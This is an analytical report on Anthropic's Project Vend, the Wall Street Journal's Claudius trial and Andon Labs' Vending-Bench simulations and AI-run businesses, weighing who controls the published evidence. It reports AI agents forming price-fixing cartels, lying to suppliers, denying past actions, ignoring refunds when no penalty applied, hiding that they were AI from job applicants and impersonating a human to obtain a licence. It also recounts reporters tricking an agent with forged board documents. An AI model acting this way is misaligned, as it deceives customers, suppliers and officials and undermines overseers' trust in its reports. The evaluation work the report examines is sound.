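Most of this disagreement comes from the trial's two purposes. Anthropic wanted to find faults in Claudius, and the reporters found plenty in three weeks. Claudius was also supposed to make a profit, and it failed. The OECD entry covers only the second purpose, classifying the events as an AI incident with "direct economic harm" and listing business as the affected party. But Anthropic had invited the attack, and the newspaper was enjoying it. A database that records this the same way as a fraud against a real shopkeeper will be a poor guide to how much damage AI agents are doing. The entry also mixes events in the newsroom with events at Anthropic's offices, so readers can't tell where the "illegal offers" it mentions were made.

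### A host that writes its own story

Anthropic gave up control of the published account by letting the Journal host the trial. As a result, readers learned the starting balance, the spending limit, the number of customers and the length of the longest trick played on Claudius, none of which Anthropic had published for its own shop. Reporters could also read and quote the newsroom's Slack conversations with Claudius. In METR's inquiry at OpenAI, by contrast, METR needed OpenAI's permission for each extract.

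Anthropic called the newsroom "an adversarial environment we didn't control". It didn't control the customers, but it supplied the model and the machine, and presumably decided when the second set-up would replace the first. It also supplied Graham, whose opinion of the result reached readers along with the reporters'. A journalist can quote Claudius refusing a PlayStation and later ordering one, but explaining the change would require the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which Andon and the developer normally hold. To check Graham's claim of progress, a newspaper would need the same kind of records from Anthropic's own shop.

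The reporters had an interest in the outcome too, since three weeks of selling meat sticks at a small profit would have made a dull column. Hardly anyone would send 140 messages just for a free snack, but the reporters had reason to because the conversation was their story. They also ran no risk, whereas a customer who forged board documents to get free stock from a real company might face prosecution. Their results are therefore a poor forecast of losses at a shop with ordinary customers.

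The accounts are more useful as a forecast of what a determined fraudster could do. Someone who hoped to steal thousands of dollars would have as much reason as Long to keep sending messages, and could have another AI model write them. The accounts include no count of failed attempts, so the number of successful tricks means little. Wilkins quotes one refusal, but with 70 people in the channel there may have been hundreds.

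In *Prepare for That Stupid World*, a blog post written the day after the story came out, Ploum (2025) argued that the story was advertising for the Journal and Anthropic that looked like journalism. He pointed to the video, in which a man from Anthropic flatters the reporters and tells them they are the best. He thinks the audience concludes that AI is funny but not very good yet, so somebody must improve it, and never asks whether anyone needs an AI to run a fridge.

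He is right that the arrangement suited both parties. Anthropic got a lot of attention for little money, and Graham's forecast reached a wide audience. But the arrangement had serious faults as an advertisement. Wilkins used the same events to argue that the technology is "woefully underdeveloped" for real economic tasks, and WBUR turned them into a warning to employers. Ploum's point about framing is harder to answer. A newspaper that borrows the machine also accepts the developer's choice of task, and a story about whether Claudius can run a snack shop leaves little room to ask why an AI should be running one.

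Neither Wilkins nor Anthropic says who provided the $1,000. If Anthropic or Andon did, the journalists received free goods paid for by a company they cover or by its contractor, and readers would want to know that before judging the story's independence.

### The New Yorker's visit

According to Fresh Air, Lewis-Kraus spent months reporting inside Anthropic for his profile, published in February 2026. He recalled that staff whisked him to a floor open to visitors, where his "PR minders" were gracious, gentle and firm. Anthropic controlled where he could go but not what he wrote. Most of the Project Vend events he described had already happened. The cube sales and the quarrel with Andon date from spring 2025, so he had to rely on records and on what people told him, while Stern could watch her shop fail.

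The article was not flattering, despite the minders. He told the programme that almost everyone he met at Anthropic thought the company and its industry were moving too fast. He also described them as people of great integrity. That may be fair, but because Anthropic escorted him, it had some say in whom he met.

Lewis-Kraus added several facts to Anthropic's account of the first month. Anthropic had written that Claudius refused orders for sensitive items, and he named fentanyl, methamphetamine, flails and broadswords among them. He traced the quarrel with Andon to shipping delays that were mostly Claudius's own fault. He also reported that the shop's net worth fell by about 17% on a single day in April. He blamed sales of tungsten cubes far below their market price, whereas Anthropic had attributed the steepest fall to buying the cubes.

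*Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known*, the aggregator Briefly's summary of an article about his visit, overstates the importance of these additions. Anthropic had already disclosed the losses, the invented contract and the blazer eight months earlier.

The two accounts also differ, less noticeably, on the discounts. In Anthropic's report, staff coaxed Claudius into issuing discount codes. Lewis-Kraus described employees who made up codes, claiming for instance that Anthropic had given them a special one for influencers, and Claudius believed them. Both may have happened. Anthropic's version fits its theory that Claudius was too eager to please, and his fits the rival theory that Claudius could not tell which customers were lying. Anthropic has the Slack messages, which would show how often each occurred.

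## What Andon Labs publishes on its own

Anthropic published the main account of the office shop, and the Wall Street Journal published the main account of the newsroom machine. Andon Labs itself writes up its simulated markets, which use commercially available models, and the several small businesses it owns and has agents manage. If the gaps in Anthropic's reports on Project Vend came from Anthropic's control over them, Andon's own reports should have smaller gaps.

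### Cartels in a simulated market

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon's simulation, the agents' vending machines share one location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon scores each one only on its own balance. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that in the July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because they appeared under human pseudonyms. An agent could report a rival to the management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) explains that every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

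Andon has reported misconduct by Claude models in this market since early 2026. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and, months later, denied having done so. Inc. quotes Andon as saying that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models".

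Andon's July results for Claude Opus 5 were similar, but TechRepublic merged two tests when it reported that the model reached a record average of $11,182 while faking supplier bids and breaking truces with rivals. Opus 5 earned the $11,182 in solo runs, where it had no rivals. It broke the truces in the Arena, where TechFeed puts it second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The record was only $245 above the average of the older Claude Opus 4.7, and Andon's leaderboard gives Opus 5's average an error margin of $2,094 either way.

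Across its Arena games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model made, because a model that refuses every truce cannot break any. Breaking a price-fixing agreement also tends to help customers by lowering prices.

The refunds are clearer evidence of bad conduct. Over six games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, about $108 more per game, and still finished ahead. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and tokens by ignoring refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

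Anthropic announced days before these results drew press coverage that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That claim and Andon's findings could both be right, although TechFeed relays an article that treated the findings as a direct challenge to the claim. Andon had also reported deception by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, so Opus 5 could lie less than those models and still lie often. Anthropic's figure presumably also covers many situations other than a market without penalties. TechRepublic's article includes no reply from Anthropic.

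Anthropic itself published some of Andon's results in its system card for Mythos, and Andon's founders would not say more about the model on a podcast. Anthropic therefore seems to have had more say over what became public about a model that was not yet on sale.

### Bad news for three developers

Once a model is on sale, Andon Labs can test it without the developer's help. Its post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six solo runs therefore cost about $2,900 with Opus 5.5 and $4,900 with Astra, which a small firm can afford. In the post, Andon criticises models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

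| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct Andon reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not been charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, made hiding duplicate shipments a policy, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

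Models often misremember prices, so Andon explains how it tells lies from mistakes. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it made the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The first test works even when Andon cannot read the model's reasoning. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false price, though a real wholesaler who knew the market might not have.

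Honesty does not necessarily lower earnings, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying at all. Two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, behaved better than their predecessors but earned less. Andon found price-fixing in Opus 4.8 but none of the other deception it had seen in earlier models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives reasons other than honesty for that model's poor score, such as sending fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid them more than $9,000 for a "membership".

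Andon also tested a possible cause of Opus 4.8's mistakes. At its highest setting, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at a lower one, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon reran the simulation at the lower setting, which nobody could do with a month in Anthropic's office, and the model did much better.

The evidence on cartels is weaker. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started every cartel across five Arena runs, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. In another set of Andon's business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even if the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Andon noted that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to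 collude, and warned against reading too much into one evaluation.

The models' awareness that they are in a simulation weakens all of these findings. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports a reply from Andon's co-founder, who says that people playing a video game know it isn't real, but it is less clear that a model can reliably tell the difference and change its behaviour accordingly. The agents that manage Andon's real businesses have since deceived people too.

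### Who runs the San Francisco store

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 with Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as its manager. Andon has described Luna's job to several news organisations, and their reports cover human help in more detail than Anthropic did for its shop. Most of the table below comes from Observer and *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

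| Task | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Lease and permits | Nothing reported | Andon signed the lease and obtained the permits |
| Fitting out | Found contractors on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid and reviewed them | Did the physical work |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose two workers | Andon became their legal employer |
| Staff schedule | Drew it up, with too few staff for busy weekends | Andon's team discussed it with Luna, which changed it; people arrange pay if Luna cancels a shift |

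Others left out much of this help when they retold the story. According to the description of Komando.com's podcast episode *World's first AI store manager* (2026), Luna used its $100,000 to sign the lease. Andon had told reporters otherwise, so it isn't to blame for the error, though it still benefits from the more impressive story.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It told an Andon employee that saying so at the start "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant said she couldn't see the interviewer's face, Luna admitted that it was an AI and had no face. Unlike Anthropic's staff, the applicants had not agreed to take part in an experiment, but Andon still disclosed the episode.

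The store's finances are easier to study than those of the office shop. According to Observer, Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. The cost estimate looks too low. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on New York Times reporting, gives the workers' pay as $22 to $24 an hour. Two people working forty hours a week at the lower rate would cost about $7,600 a month. With the $7,500 rent, that comes to about $15,100 before stock. Either the two "full-time" workers do fewer hours, or Luna left out costs that Andon pays.

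Even by Luna's figures, the store loses between $6,300 and $8,300 a month. At that rate, $100,000 would last 12 to 16 months, and Luna has already spent part of it on opening the shop. Backlund hopes to keep the store open for the full three-year lease, so Andon will probably have to put in more money unless sales roughly double. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders called that unlikely but thought that better models could eventually make a profit.

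### What visitors saw

Backlund told Observer that Luna had done well at setting prices and handling logistics, but the details in Spider's Web make that hard to accept. The shop had no price tags, so a customer had to pick up a phone and ask Luna, which praised the choice and then named the price. A printed mug cost $28 and a handful of pistachios $14. Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop. Errors in the staff schedule closed the store for several days.

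SFGate, a San Francisco news site, sent a reporter to the shop in September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes the visit in its full headline as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". The shop is losing money, but finding it empty on one visit is weak evidence of how bad business is. Luna's revenue estimate works out to $200 to $270 a day. If customers spend $20 each on average, that is 10 to 14 customers a day, so a visitor would often find nobody else there.

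The store is open to the public, so journalists could see the empty aisles and missing price tags without an escort from Andon or Anthropic. But they depended on Andon for revenue figures and for accounts of what happened between Luna and its staff.

That dependence matters for the best-known event of the summer. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote, and somebody had to remind it. The dismissal was largely Luna's decision if that person only suggested rereading the staff handbook, but largely the person's if they set out the worker's record and asked what the policy required. A headline saying that an AI fired a worker also leaves out Andon, which had promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an A.I.'s judgment alone" and, as the legal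 employer, could have refused to go along with the dismissal.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, called the store a marketing tool with no other clear purpose, and admitted that his own reporting helped Andon. He is right about the publicity, but if the store existed only for marketing, Andon would have little reason to reveal that its agent hid from job applicants that it was an AI.

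### The café, the radio project and fifteen tiny companies

The café in Stockholm made 10,000 Swedish kronor, or about $1,068, in its first week, according to Observer. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, an undated summary by a news aggregator, gives a later total of 44,000 kronor. The café's first manager, an agent called Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that the eggs would explode.

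More seriously, Mona impersonated an Andon employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, on the assumption that officials would give priority to a human. Claudius had also claimed to be human, but mostly to colleagues who knew better, whereas Mona deceived a public authority to get something from it. This is a single case, but it can't be explained as a model playing along with a simulation.

Andon Labs' website lists a radio project with the store and café under the heading "Real-world". The site also has a page for *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. The page shows fifteen ventures, including a translation service and a seller of funeral programmes. All fifteen had lost money, from $18 to $503 each. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742.

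The page lists the ventures in groups of five, apparently one group for each developer. Anthropic's models made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $1,013. Google's made one sale and lost $1,282. OpenAI's sold nothing and lost $447. They did best on profit because they spent the least. All fifteen ventures lost money, so a model that did nothing would have ranked first. The ranking is so far weak evidence of which model is best at business, but it does show that all of them are far from the million in the test's name.

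### Evidence for and against Andon's independence

The best evidence of Andon's independence is that it has criticised its own customers. Anthropic was one of its earliest customers, and Andon has reported misconduct in one Claude model after another, as well as the improvements in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI's Sam Altman had used Andon's results to mock Anthropic, yet in September Andon reported that GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers.

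But publishing criticism can also help Andon's business. A report that vending machine agents formed a cartel gets more attention than an average score, and results that embarrass one developer are useful to its rivals. Developers may also tolerate criticism of a simulated shop more readily than criticism of what happened in their own offices, so Andon's frankness about the simulation doesn't show how frank it can be about the offices. It has published no comparable account of the machines at xAI and OpenAI.

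Andon also wants to show that agents are capable. Backlund told Observer that if people focus only on failures, "the message that these are actually quite capable doesn't come across". That is an odd priority for a firm assessing its own store, and it may explain his praise for Luna's logistics. Andon also has a growing commercial interest in that message, because it was opening up its own platform, according to a September report on Slashdot. Luna ran on a Claude model when the store opened, so Andon relied on Anthropic even for its own experiment.

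Outsiders have few ways to check the numbers. Epoch AI also publishes Vending-Bench 2 scores, but it takes them from Andon's leaderboard, so they are not a second measurement. Other researchers can run the same models with the instructions Andon has published, but a proper check would also need the simulated suppliers and customers.

Andon discloses some of the details that Anthropic's reports leave out. For the simulation, it gives the starting money, the number of runs, the error margins and the cost of the model. For the store, it has told reporters the budget, the rent and who signed the lease. Anthropic could have published the equivalent facts about its own shop.

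Andon does not appear to have published a count of how often its staff stepped in at the store, and its August 2025 safety report omitted about as much as Anthropic's first report had. Andon owns the store, so Anthropic's control can't explain the missing count. The likelier reasons are that small interventions such as reminders are tedious to record, and that a full count would make the agent look less independent. Both reasons apply equally to Andon and Anthropic.
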